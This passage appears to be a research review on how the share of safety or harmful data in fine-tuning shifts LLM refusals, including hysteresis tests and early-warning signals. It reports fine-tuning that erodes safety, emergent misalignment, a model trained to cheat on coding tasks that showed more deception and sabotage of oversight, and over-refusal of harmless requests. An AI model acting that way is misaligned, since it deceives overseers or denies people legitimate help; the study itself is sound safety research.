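The width of the basin in random directions is also a poor guide to how far fine-tuning can safely go. *AsFT* (2025) found that models tolerate much larger changes along the line between the unaligned and aligned weights than in harmful directions at right angles to it. A calculation shows how large such differences could be. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-7B keeps an average safety score of at least 0.9 when random noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 is added to every weight. With about seven billion weights, this noise moves the model a total distance of about 250. The study uses the result to derive a minimum level of safety after fine-tuning. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over such noise, the standard guarantee after a move of length $d$ in any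 direction is

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.9) - d/0.003\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee falls to 0.5 at a distance of only 0.0038. Fine-tuning may well go much further without harm, but the noise test cannot guarantee it.

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that fine-tuning on a task unrelated to safety first moves the weights in directions that barely affect safety, and that the curvature of the loss then steers them towards directions that affect it more. If so, a model could pass a safety test early in the run and still lose its safety behaviour later.

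Adding safety data during fine-tuning can preserve a model's refusals. When Peng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B-chat on harmful examples alone, 95.4% of 520 harmful requests succeeded. When they added an equal number of safety examples, 0.2% succeeded, the same as before fine-tuning. They tested only these two safety shares (the fraction of training examples that are safety examples), 0 and 0.50. Qi and colleagues had earlier tested shares in between on GPT-3.5 Turbo, also with a fixed set of harmful examples. The percentage of replies with the worst rating was 91.8% with no safety data, 72.1% at a safety share of 0.09, 26.4% at 0.33 and 23.0% at 0.50. The largest drop, 46 points between 0.09 and 0.33, averages just under 2 points for each 0.01 of share, which is consistent with either a steep, steady decline or a sudden one.

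### How much safety data is enough

When the rest of the fine-tuning data is harmless, a small share of safety data may be enough to preserve some refusals. Qi and colleagues added 250, 500 or 1,000 safety examples to Alpaca and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on each mixture. The harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% without safety examples to 21.8%, 19.7% and 22.1%, respectively. With 330 test requests, each rate has a standard error of just over 2 points, so the three mixtures are statistically indistinguishable. Nearly all the benefit came from the first 250 examples, but no mixture brought the rate back to the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

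Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, got better results with safety data the model itself had generated. They collected harmful requests and the model's own replies, replaced the unsafe replies with safe ones, and mixed the result with maths problems. They varied the safety share from 0 to 0.3 while keeping the total number of examples fixed, and concluded that 0.1 was enough. At that share, OLMo2's rate of harmful replies on WildJailbreak, a set of requests that includes attempts to get round refusals, fell from 2.94% to 1.67%.

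Adding more safety data sometimes made the model more harmful. As the share rose to 0.3, Llama 3's rate of harmful replies on the same test increased from 0.86% to 8.07% after training on one set of maths problems and from 0.62% to 4.54% after training on another. Fang and colleagues saw this U-shape in most cases and suggest that too much additional data blurs the model's safety boundaries. The larger increase averages about 0.4 percentage points for each 0.01 of share, so it could have been gradual.

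The make-up of the safety data may have changed along with its share. Fang and colleagues wanted half of it to be requests that the model had originally answered unsafely, but these made up less than 10% of the supply. At a high share they could run out, leaving mostly requests that the model already handled well. Llama 3 gave harmful replies 0.58% of the time on average when the unsafely answered requests were included with corrected replies, compared with 4.99% when they were left out. A sweep that kept the proportion of corrected replies fixed would show whether the share itself causes the rebound.

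The choice of safety dataset can matter more than its share. Fang and colleagues compared their own data with two public datasets, each at a share of 0.1. The table gives the average percentage of harmful replies after fine-tuning.

| Model | No safety data | GR-SAP | Aegis | BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 | 0.95% | 0.50% | 2.53% | 14.01% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 0.58% | 3.62% | 31.60% |
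| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 10.70% | 11.78% | 42.21% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 13.68% | 12.81% | 43.42% |

For Llama 3, switching from one "safety" dataset to another while keeping the share at 0.1 could increase harmful replies more than fiftyfold. *DataRx* (2026) found a similar contrast when it varied the share of safety data. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced the number of harmful requests that succeeded, while more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. The likely cause in both studies is that BeaverTails contains poor-quality answers. A curve of safety against share therefore applies only to the dataset used, and the curve for another dataset can slope in the opposite direction.

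### The cost of refusing too much

A high share of safety data can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 safety examples alone. The share of WildJailbreak requests that succeeded fell from 18.3% to 0.05%, but accuracy on the MMLU exam fell from 54.5% to 9.3%, far below chance. They read some of the replies and found that such models frequently refused harmless instructions. When they added 12,000 general examples, MMLU accuracy rose to 63.4%, but 15.3% of the WildJailbreak requests succeeded again.

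In a separate sweep, Mou and colleagues kept the 4,000 safety examples and added between 4,000 and 20,000 general ones, which lowered the safety share from 0.50 to 0.17. Adding more general data preserved more of the model's abilities but reduced the gain in safety. They describe this as a trade-off and report no threshold. The trade-off also depends on how the developer trains the model. When they trained only a small adapter on the safety data, without any general data, 0.45% of WildJailbreak requests succeeded and exam accuracy stayed at 53.5%.

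*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar trade-off for an 8-billion-parameter model. Adding an equal number of harmless prompts worded like attacks raised the attack success rate from 2.1% to 5.1% with one selection of safety examples and from 3.1% to 7.9% with another. The refusal rate on harmless prompts of this kind fell from 74–84% to 30–51%. The safety examples were the same in both conditions, so halving their share raised the attack success rate by only about 3 to 5 percentage points.

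Combining safety and over-refusal into one score can conceal such movements. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to refuse harmful prompts and answer benign ones. They tested 24 combinations, using between 8 and 128 harmful prompts and 1, 2, 5 or 10 times as many benign ones, so the share of harmful prompts ranged from 0.50 down to 0.09. Their method trains a model on its own replies, guided by a copy of the model that has a safety instruction. It beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 24 combinations for one model and in 22 for another, and they conclude that it is insensitive to the composition of the data.

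A method can beat another everywhere and still give unstable results. In a related test with 96 harmful prompts, Qwen3-1.7B's combined score averaged 88.4% across the ratios (standard deviation 1.5 points). But its refusal rate on one set of harmless prompts averaged 19.0% (standard deviation 17.6 points), and its rate of harmful replies on one test averaged 9.3% (standard deviation 9.7 points). Changes in the two kinds of error largely offset each other in the combined score. Fu and colleagues also picked the checkpoint with the best combined score from each run, which would make that score look steadier. They used a single seed, so the variation may not all come from the ratio.

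### Sixteen prompts per run

A study of a small Brazilian model shows how easily a difference of a few test answers can look like a change in behaviour. In *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026) fine-tuned a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 1,539 examples of refusals, 280 of helpful answers to legitimate requests, and a varying amount of general data. They trained one model at each of six shares of general data and tested each model with 16 harmful prompts. The intervals in the table are calculated from the number of refusals.

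| Share of general data | Harmful prompts refused | Safety score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 81–100% |
| 0.20 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 81–100% |
| 0.30 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 81–100% |
| 0.40 | 15 of 16 | 93.8% | 72–99% |
| 0.50 | 14 of 16 | 87.5% | 64–97% |
| 0.60 | 15 of 16 | 93.8% | 72–99% |

The safety percentage seems to hold steady up to a share of 0.30, fall to a low at 0.50 and then partly recover, but the fall represents two fewer refusals and the recovery one more.

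To calculate an interval, let $\hat p$ be the measured rate, $n$ the number of prompts and $z = 1.96$. The Wilson interval, which works better than the usual "plus or minus" formula for small samples and rates near 100%, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

For 14 refusals out of 16, $\hat p = 0.875$. The numerator is $0.995 \pm 0.202$ and the denominator is 1.240, so the interval runs from 64.0% to 96.5%. It overlaps every other interval in the table.

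The scores could have come from six equally safe models. Together the models refused 92 of 96 prompts, or 95.8%. If that were the true rate at every share, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of the six models refused 14 prompts or fewer. But the scores could also reflect a real drop. The true rate could have fallen from nearly 100% at a share of 0.30 to 75% at 0.40, since both rates are within their intervals.

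A researcher would need about 340 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 93.8% and 87.5%, if the two tests were independent. Menezes and colleagues acknowledge that their scan is exploratory and recommend 150 to 300 prompts per category. They tested their final model, which had a general share of 0.48, on 218 prompts. It scored 97.2%, with an interval from 94.1% to 98.7%, compared with 93.8% on the 16-prompt test.

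Scoring errors also matter more in a small test. Automatic scoring counted six of the final model's replies as failures to refuse, but Menezes and colleagues read them and found that four were refusals in unexpected wording. In a test of 16 prompts, one such error would shift the score by 6.25 points, which is the difference between the scores at shares of 0.50 and 0.60. The scan also had only one run per share, so it cannot show how much the seed affects the score.

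### Share or number of examples

Fang and colleagues varied the share of safety data while keeping the total number of examples fixed, so every extra safety example replaced a maths problem. Mou and colleagues kept the number of safety examples fixed and added general data. In both experiments, the number of examples of at least one kind changed along with the share of safety data, so either could cause a change in refusals.

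For an earlier version of the Brazilian model, Menezes and colleagues greatly increased the number of refusal examples but kept 200 general ones, so the share of general data fell from 0.49 to 0.11. The model's refusals of legitimate requests nearly doubled, to 50%. Either the smaller share of general data or the larger number of refusal examples could explain this, since the number of general examples had not changed. When the team raised the number of general examples to 1,700 and left the refusal examples alone, the share returned to 0.49 and unnecessary refusals fell to 23.5%. The larger number of refusal examples was therefore not enough by itself to keep unnecessary refusals high, but the drop could have come from the higher share of general examples, their higher number, or both.

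Some effects of bad data depend on the number of bad examples more than on their share, so no single critical share applies to every dataset. Suppose a behaviour changes once a model has seen 500 bad examples. The change occurs at a share of 0.10 in a dataset of 5,000 examples and at 0.001 in one of 500,000. A developer who measured the threshold on the small dataset would badly overestimate the safe share in the large one. Adding good data would lower the share of bad examples but would not prevent the change.

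Whether a shift in the mixture counts as slight depends on whether the number of documents from a source matters or their share. In a pre-training set of a billion documents, changing a source's share by 0.0001 adds or removes 100,000 of its documents. If the number matters, a large change in behaviour would be less surprising than the tiny change in share suggests.

Repeating a sweep with datasets of different sizes can help separate the two explanations. If the share determines the behaviour, as it appeared to for the synthetic biographies, the curves should line up when plotted against the share. They should line up against the number of examples if that number determines the behaviour instead.

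## Raising a training setting and lowering it again

The sweeps above trained a separate model at each share, so they could not have detected hysteresis, which is the best evidence for a fold. If two models finish training at the same setting but score differently on the same test, the models must differ, since even a very steep scoring rule gives identical models the same score on average. Two coexisting minima explain the difference, as in the one-weight model. A merely steep curve does not, because it has only one minimum at each setting, and both models should end up there whether the setting was raised or lowered to reach that point.

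Ecologists use the same reasoning. *Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* links hysteresis directly to the existence of alternative stable states. An abrupt change alone is weaker evidence for such states. *Macroalgae size refuge from herbivory promotes alternative stable states on coral reefs* describes a simulation in which a small change in grazing often turned a coral reef into an algal one, but two stable states coexisted in only about 6% of the parameter combinations.

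Hysteresis alone does not quite prove that there is a fold. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* describes experimental ecosystems in which reduced gas exchange increased hysteresis while oxygen levels still changed continuously, and it attributes the hysteresis to something other than two stable states. A convincing case for a fold must therefore also show a jump at each end of the loop.

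### A sweep of preference training

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) looked for both jumps and hysteresis in language models by varying the strength setting of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The training data stayed the same throughout, and most of the tests measured reasoning or formatting rather than safety.

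For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the starting point, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The bracket measures how far the model has shifted towards the preferred answer. Pollanen varied $\beta$.

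The sweep covered 13 values of $\beta$ from 0.0005 to 0.1 in three open models with seven billion parameters each. Every run started from the original model and lasted 200 steps. Pollanen then compared the log-probabilities of correct and incorrect answers to 14 test questions, or probes. A positive margin means that the model favours the correct answer. Mistral-7B had these average margins on the three logic probes, with one run per setting:

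| $\beta$ | Logic margin |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −0.40 |
| 0.006 | −0.23 |
| 0.008 | +0.16 |
| 0.009 | −0.06 |
| 0.010 | +0.04 |
| 0.012 | +0.15 |
| 0.015 | −0.04 |
| 0.020 | −0.02 |
| 0.050 | −0.44 |
| 0.100 | −0.38 |

Pollanen describes this as a sharp reorganisation, with positive preference margins in a narrow range near 0.01. Training also became steadier between 0.008 and 0.009, where the average step-to-step change in the margin fell by 37%.

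The other two models behaved differently. LLaMA-2-7B's formatting and resistance to false claims changed, but its logic margin stayed negative, even when Pollanen varied the learning rate twentyfold at three of the settings. Qwen-1.5-7B showed smooth trade-offs between abilities. A developer who finds a gradual response in one model therefore cannot assume that another will also respond gradually.

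The sharpness in Mistral is open to doubt because only the average margin changed sign inside the pocket, and no single logic question went from wrong to right there. At 0.010, the three logic margins were −0.62, +2.38 and −1.62. Across the sweep, the model always favoured the correct answer to one syllogism and never favoured it on a question about ordering. It favoured the correct answer to the other syllogism only at 0.001, far outside the pocket.

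Differences between seeds add to the doubt. Over five seeds at 0.006, where Pollanen found the greatest variation, the logic margin had a variance of 0.016, or a standard deviation of about 0.13. If neighbouring settings vary by a similar amount, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The drop of 0.22 between 0.008 and 0.009 could then easily be chance, though the rise of 0.39 between 0.006 and 0.008 is less likely to be. Pollanen acknowledges that the sign can flip between seeds. LLaMA-2's logic variance at 0.006 was 27 times lower.

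### Two routes to the same setting

To test for hysteresis, Pollanen trained Mistral to a final setting of 0.01 by two routes, with five seeds each. The direct route was 200 steps at 0.01, and the detour was 200 steps at 0.02 followed by 200 at 0.01. The table also includes the single run from the sweep.

| Ability | Probes | Single run at 0.01 | Direct route | Detour | p-value (paired t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
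| Logic | 3 | +0.04 | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Format | 4 | −0.90 | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
| Resisting false claims | 2 | +1.25 | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

The last row, which Pollanen calls sycophancy, is the most closely related to safety, but its result was not statistically significant. A single run is also weak evidence here, since the run in the sweep scored two points higher than the five-seed average for the same setting.

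For logic, a rank test gave a p-value of 0.0625, the lowest possible with five pairs. If the route made no difference, all five pairs would still point in the same direction 2 times in 32. The rank test therefore supports the t-test result as strongly as it can with so few pairs. However, Pollanen tested three abilities, and neither significant result would pass the usual correction for three tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.017.

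The larger problem is that the detour models had twice as much training, which could explain their lower scores without the time spent at 0.02. Pollanen reports no runs of 400 steps at 0.01 for comparison. Pollanen notes that the detour models did worse despite the extra steps, but more preference training can do harm. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026), ordinary DPO training lowered one model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 32 percentage points.

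A matched test would also approach 0.01 from below. *Unsupervised neural-implicit laser absorption tomography for quantitative imaging of unsteady flames* (2025) used this design on networks that reconstruct images of flames. It started one group of ten networks at a lower value of a training setting and another group of ten at a higher value, then switched both to the same final value halfway through training. Both groups quickly began to follow the same path as networks trained at the final value throughout, so there was no hysteresis.

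It is also unclear whether a $\beta$ of 0.02 is the harsher setting. Pollanen treats a larger $\beta$ as stronger pressure, but in the formula it seems to restrain the model. To reach a loss of 0.31, the bracket must be 100 when $\beta$ is 0.01 but only 50 when $\beta$ is 0.02. A smaller $\beta$ therefore lets the model move further from the reference before the loss levels off. If 0.02 is the gentler setting, the detour began with it, and the extra training becomes a more plausible cause of the damage.

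More seeds would not make up for having so few probes. The logic margin differed by 0.41 between the routes, which a change of about 1.2 on just one of the three questions could produce. Pollanen's result justifies a better test, but it does not establish a fold and is not direct evidence about data shares.

### Undoing misalignment with good data

Wang and colleagues reversed a change in behaviour by switching the training data. They took the GPT-4o model that they had fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen from 17.7% to 0.1% with secure code and to 0.5% with health advice. The remaining 0.1% was a single ambiguous answer.

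The recovery was less complete on a broader set of tests. Every kind of misaligned behaviour decreased, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Data from another subject may therefore suppress the broad misalignment without fully removing the insecure coding that caused it.

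The quick recovery does not rule out hysteresis, because the experiment took the share of bad data straight from 1 to 0. Even in the one-weight model, which has strong hysteresis, the unsafe minimum disappears once the share falls below about 0.31. A test for hysteresis has to hold the share at intermediate values, where both minima could exist.

Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless conversations, with three seeds for each amount. After 10,000 conversations, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. With the code cue, 0.41% of their answers were misaligned, compared with 0% for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. If each of the three models answered each of the eight questions 100 times, that is about ten misaligned answers in 2,400. The team found the same pattern when they replaced the conversations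 with Alpaca's ordinary instructions.

The order of the data made a large difference. Over both stages, insecure code made up about 6,000 of 16,000 examples, a share of 0.375. When the team mixed the two kinds of data in a single dataset, a share of only 0.20 produced misalignment 22.3% of the time with the same cue. The amounts of training may differ, so this is not a controlled comparison. But the most recent data largely determined the model's behaviour, which is evidence against strong hysteresis, in which the older behaviour would persist.

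### Differences that ordinary tests miss

Two models with nearly the same refusal rate can respond differently to further training. Lu and colleagues took a partly trained OLMo-2 model with a billion parameters and continued its pre-training on 500 million tokens of either web text or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. After identical fine-tuning, the two models' refusal rates were about a percentage point apart. The same DPO training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 points in the safety-text model, averaged over three seeds.

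To isolate the effect of order, two more models were trained on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusals by about 21 points on average when the safety text came last and by about 36 points when it came first. The protection had a drawback, since the model trained on safety text alone also refused more harmless requests than the web-text model.

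This is path dependence in actual refusals, which Pollanen's experiment did not measure. It is not hysteresis in the share, because each kind of text came in a separate block and no model returned to an earlier mixture. But it shows that a developer comparing two routes should test both how the resulting models behave at the end and how they react to more training.

### Elasticity and the traces of earlier training

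Why does further training undo safety behaviour so easily? Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that a model behaves elastically, tending to return to what it learned in pre-training. They compare the pre-training and alignment data to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches both, but the stiffer spring stretches less. In their theory, the size of a dataset acts as its stiffness, so

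$$|D_{\text{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pre}} \approx |D_{\text{align}}|\,\Delta_{\text{align}},$$

where $\Delta$ is how much further the model's predictions move from each dataset when it trains on something new. If the pre-training data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the new training disturbs the fit to the alignment data about 10,000 times as much.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster at first and then more slowly. In related tests, the initial drop was faster in larger models and in models with more pre-training.

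Elasticity explains why safety is fragile, but it does not predict hysteresis. An ideal spring's length depends only on the current force, not on past forces. The theorem behind the analogy has the same property because it treats the model as if it had learned all the datasets together, so its result depends on their sizes but not their order.

Later evidence shows the return is incomplete. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned models towards a behaviour, reversed it with opposing data, and selected checkpoints whose behaviour scores had returned close to their starting level. When they retrained these checkpoints on the original fine-tuning data, models that had trained longer in the first stage relearned the behaviour faster. This held for safe replies, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of film reviews.

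The difference was also visible before the relearning began. In one run of Gemma-2-2B, the average log-probability per token of the safety data was −1.376 before any safety training. It was −1.152 after 128 steps of safety training and a full reversal of the behaviour, and −1.041 after 1,024 steps and a reversal. In the last case, the geometric average of the probabilities the model gave to the safety data's tokens was still about 40% higher than at the start. Two other seeds gave similar results. For the misalignment data, the traces also persisted but did not grow as steadily with training time.

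A model can keep such traces without a fold. Huang and colleagues point out that linear models with a squared loss can also retain parts of an earlier solution, although their loss has no separate minima. If harmless data determine one weight but do not affect a second, the second keeps the value the earlier data gave it, and any behaviours that depend on it persist. This is the problem of flat directions again, so traces of past training are not enough to show that there are two competing minima.

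How long the traces last matters for any test. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pre-trained small models on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that no longer used half of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules but could still interpret them for far longer, often by orders of magnitude in training steps. The time until a model stopped using a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, while the time until it lost the underlying representation was inversely proportional to the learning rate squared. Halving the rate would therefore double the time to stop using a rule and quadruple the time to lose its representation. A model's weights may still be changing after its behaviour has become steady.

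### The missing test with data shares

None of these experiments raised and then lowered the share of bad data in small steps. In a direct test, a researcher could first train a model with the share at 0.05, then raise the share to 0.95 in steps of 0.05 and lower it again the same way. Each stage would continue from the previous stage's weights, and the researcher would measure misalignment at every stage.

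The share of bad data should stay above 0 and below 1. In a linear model with a squared loss, every share in that range constrains the same combinations of weights, because both data sources are present. The path taken to a share then makes no difference once training has settled. At a share of 0, the bad data no longer constrains the weights, and traces of earlier training on it can remain even without a fold. Language models are not linear, but avoiding the end points would remove this simple source of memory.

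The experiment should also control for the total amount of training, because on the way down a model has trained for longer and seen more bad examples than it had at the same share on the way up. A second group of models could follow the opposite order, starting at 0.95, falling to 0.05 and rising again. If there are two stable states, models in both groups should be more misaligned when they reach 0.50 from above than when they reach it from below. If longer training is the cause, the later visit to 0.50 should differ from the earlier one in the same way in both groups. The learning rate should stay constant, because the usual gradual reduction would slow later changes and could itself create a gap.

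Slow learning can also look like hysteresis, so the researcher should repeat the loop at different speeds. *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models* (2024) did this with a different kind of network. It raised and lowered an external field in small increments, started each stage from the state where the previous one ended, and varied the number of sampling steps per stage from 10 upwards. The network's weights stayed fixed, but the same design can be applied to training.

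Suppose behaviour lags 200 steps behind the share, and the share changes by 0.05 every 500 steps. The share then moves by about 0.02 during the lag, so the upward and downward curves are about 0.04 apart. Halving the speed shrinks the gap to about 0.02. In the one-weight model, the gap between the two folds stays at 0.385 however slowly the share changes. A gap that levels off at a positive value as the share changes more slowly, with a jump at each edge, would therefore be much better evidence for a fold than a single comparison between two routes.

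The test also needs many seeds. If all ten matched pairs differ in the same direction, the rank test's p-value would be 0.002, low enough to stay significant after correcting for several comparisons. The researcher should plot each seed's loop separately, because an average could hide the jumps. Questions with and without cues from the bad data would also need separate curves, since a model could return to normal on ordinary questions but stay misaligned on questions with those cues.

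## Whether an approaching jump can be detected

Raising and then lowering the share of one kind of training data can reveal a fold, but only after the model has jumped. A developer would rather have a warning while the model still behaves well. Researchers look for such warnings in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues write that predicting a critical threshold before a system reaches it is extremely difficult, but that work in several fields suggests generic warning signals exist.

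### Slower recovery and larger fluctuations

The best-known signal is critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a fold. In training, a small displacement of a weight from a loss minimum with curvature $\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\lambda t}$ over a time $t$, so recovery is slower when the curvature is smaller. Near the fold in the one-weight model, the curvature at the safe minimum is approximately $3.7\sqrt{0.6925-s}$, in line with the earlier square-root rule.

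Fluctuations grow for the same reason. Each training step uses a random batch of examples, which adds noise to the weights. If this noise is small and has strength $\sigma$, the variance of the weight around its minimum is $\sigma^2/(2\lambda)$, so the same noise causes larger fluctuations when the curvature $\lambda$ is lower.

| Share $s$ | Curvature | Time to halve a displacement | Variance relative to a share of 0.50 |
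|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.60 | 1.32 | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 0.69 | 0.19 | 3.6 | 10.5 |
| 0.692 | 0.08 | 8.7 | 25 |

The variance rises about tenfold between shares of 0.50 and 0.69, but most of the rise comes in the last 0.04. At 0.65, more than three quarters of the way to the fold, the variance has only slightly more than doubled. A researcher would need about 35 independent measurements at each share for an 80% chance of detecting that increase, and about seven for the tenfold increase. With only three seeds per share, a researcher would probably miss both.

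A researcher could look for this signal in a language model by holding the share constant, continuing training, and recording the log-odds of refusal at many checkpoints. The learning rate would have to stay constant too, because lowering it also shrinks the fluctuations in the log-odds. The researcher could also train the model on unrelated data for a few steps, then measure how long the log-odds take to return to their previous level. None of the sweeps described so far included either measurement.

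A large network fluctuates in many directions, but at an ordinary fold only one of them loses its curvature, so a behaviour that does not depend on that direction gives no warning. Yu, MacLaren and Masuda (2025), in *Using covariance of node states to design early warning signals*, studied a similar problem in simulated networks of interacting parts. In a chain of four parts, where the outer two received much less noise than the inner two, the variances of the outer two alone gave the clearest signal. Adding the covariance between them made it less clear. Detecting an approaching jump can therefore depend as much on which quantities a researcher measures as on how often they are measured.

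### Jumps without a warning and warnings without a jump

At an exchange of minima, the curvature need not approach zero. The linear networks that Ladewig and colleagues analysed show this in the earlier case, where the penalty is 0.2 and a pattern occurs only in source B. In a network with one hidden layer that has not learned the pattern, the lowest curvature is $0.2 - s$. It reaches zero at a share of $s = 0.2$, so fluctuations grow strongly there, but the network then learns the pattern gradually. With two hidden layers, the curvature stays at 0.2 whatever the share, even at 0.598, where the minimum that includes the pattern becomes the lowest. A developer watching for growing fluctuations would therefore see them before the gradual change but not before the jump.

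Whether there is any warning also depends on the direction of change. If a two-layer network has already learned the pattern and B's share then falls, the network's recovery slows as the share approaches a fold at 0.525. By analogy, there might be some warning before a model loses a safety behaviour as the safety data shrink, but none before it acquires a bad behaviour from a growing share of bad data.

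Noise can also carry a model over the hilltop before it reaches the fold. A standard approximation for the average waiting time is

$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{\lambda\,|\lambda_h|}}\; e^{2\Delta L/\sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda_h$ is the curvature at the hilltop and $\Delta L$ is the hilltop's height above the minimum. In the one-weight model, this height falls from 0.25 at a share of 0.50 to 0.082 at 0.60 and 0.025 at 0.65. With $\sigma^2 = 0.02$, the average wait falls from about 300 billion time units to 21,000 and then to about 100. A run that lasts a few thousand units at each share would probably jump between 0.60 and 0.65, where the variance has only roughly doubled.

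The same problem arises in climate science. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, examined a detailed ice-core record of abrupt climate changes and ruled out a loss of stability as their cause. They concluded that random fluctuations had probably set off the changes, which would make them very hard to predict.

### Detectors trained on simulations

Some researchers train neural networks to recognise an approaching transition instead of relying on one statistic. Dylewsky, Kéfi and colleagues (2025), in *Neural models for prediction of spatially patterned phase transitions*, did this with three simulated systems, including a model of dryland vegetation that can collapse into desert. The detectors worked well on the systems they were trained on. On other systems, some did almost as well and others did no better than chance. A detector trained on the vegetation model worked on a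 second system, but one trained on that second system did poorly on the vegetation model.

Another possible sign is flickering, in which noise makes a system switch back and forth between two stable states before it settles in one. Babazadeh Maghsoodlo, Anand and Bauch (2025), in *Echoes Before Collapse*, trained a detector for it on simple simulated equations and tested it on six unfamiliar ones. For comparison, they included runs in which the noise grew and shrank but the system came no closer to a transition. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Variance rose in both kinds of run, so in most of the systems it scored close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The trained detector scored much higher on all six.

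On real data, the method detected flickering in two temperature records of hibernating dormice and in an Ethiopian climate record, but missed it in two other dormouse records. The researchers also note that some transitions happen without flickering beforehand.

In a language model, the equivalent of flickering might be a single run that alternates between good and bad behaviour, or a split between seeds at the same share. Neither team tested its detectors on language-model training, and they may not work there, since their results on unfamiliar systems were uneven. Training a detector for this purpose would require many sweeps with known jumps, and none of the safety sweeps described so far contains a confirmed jump.

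### Changes inside the model before its answers change

A language model's internal activity can change before its answers do. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI studied this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active when fine-tuning made GPT-4o misaligned. One responds mainly to the speech of morally questionable characters, so they named it the toxic persona feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, so the feature seems to help cause misalignment.

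When 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, this feature was already substantially more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. This was true for both insecure code and bad health advice.

A small exploratory experiment found a similar gap in Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. The models were fine-tuned on good and bad medical advice mixed in varying proportions, and their internal activity was compared with that of a model fine-tuned only on good advice. When 5% of the advice was bad, the activity had moved 28% as far as it did when all the advice was bad. At 10%, it had moved 45% as far. But when the models were asked ordinary questions, judges flagged a meaningful number of answers only if all the advice had been bad. With questions designed to expose the problem, they did so when half of it was bad.

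These results could be an early warning of a jump. The toxic persona feature was also more active in a model that Wang and colleagues trained to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the usual misalignment test, but other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature is less useful for predicting where behaviour will change. It was more active from a share of 0.05 for both kinds of data, while misalignment became measurable only at 0.25 for health advice and 0.75 for code.

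Alternatively, the model may change gradually while the score barely moves until late in the process, as in the earlier example of refusal rates. Suppose the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise from −10 to 0 in proportion to the internal change. When that change is 28% complete, the misalignment rate is 0.07%, and a test with 800 answers would often find no misaligned ones. The rate is 0.4% when the change is 45% complete and 50% when it is fully complete.

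The Llama results fit the gradual reading better. Raising the share of bad advice from 0 to 0.05 produced 28% of the internal change, going from 0.05 to 0.10 produced another 17%, and going from 0.10 to 1 produced the remaining 55%. A model approaching a fold should change faster as it gets closer, but here the change slowed. The measurement is crude because it counts every change in internal activity, including harmless changes of style. Two models fine-tuned on the same good advice with different seeds would also differ somewhat, so part of the 28% may not come from the bad advice. Tracking the log-probability of misaligned answers at closely spaced shares would be a better test.

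Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, a judge could recognise it, and the fine-tuning was short. They also ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without any misalignment questions. The toxic persona feature was still among the 100 whose activity had increased most, but a developer would have had to recognise that it was important among the others.

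### Measuring a model's response to its data

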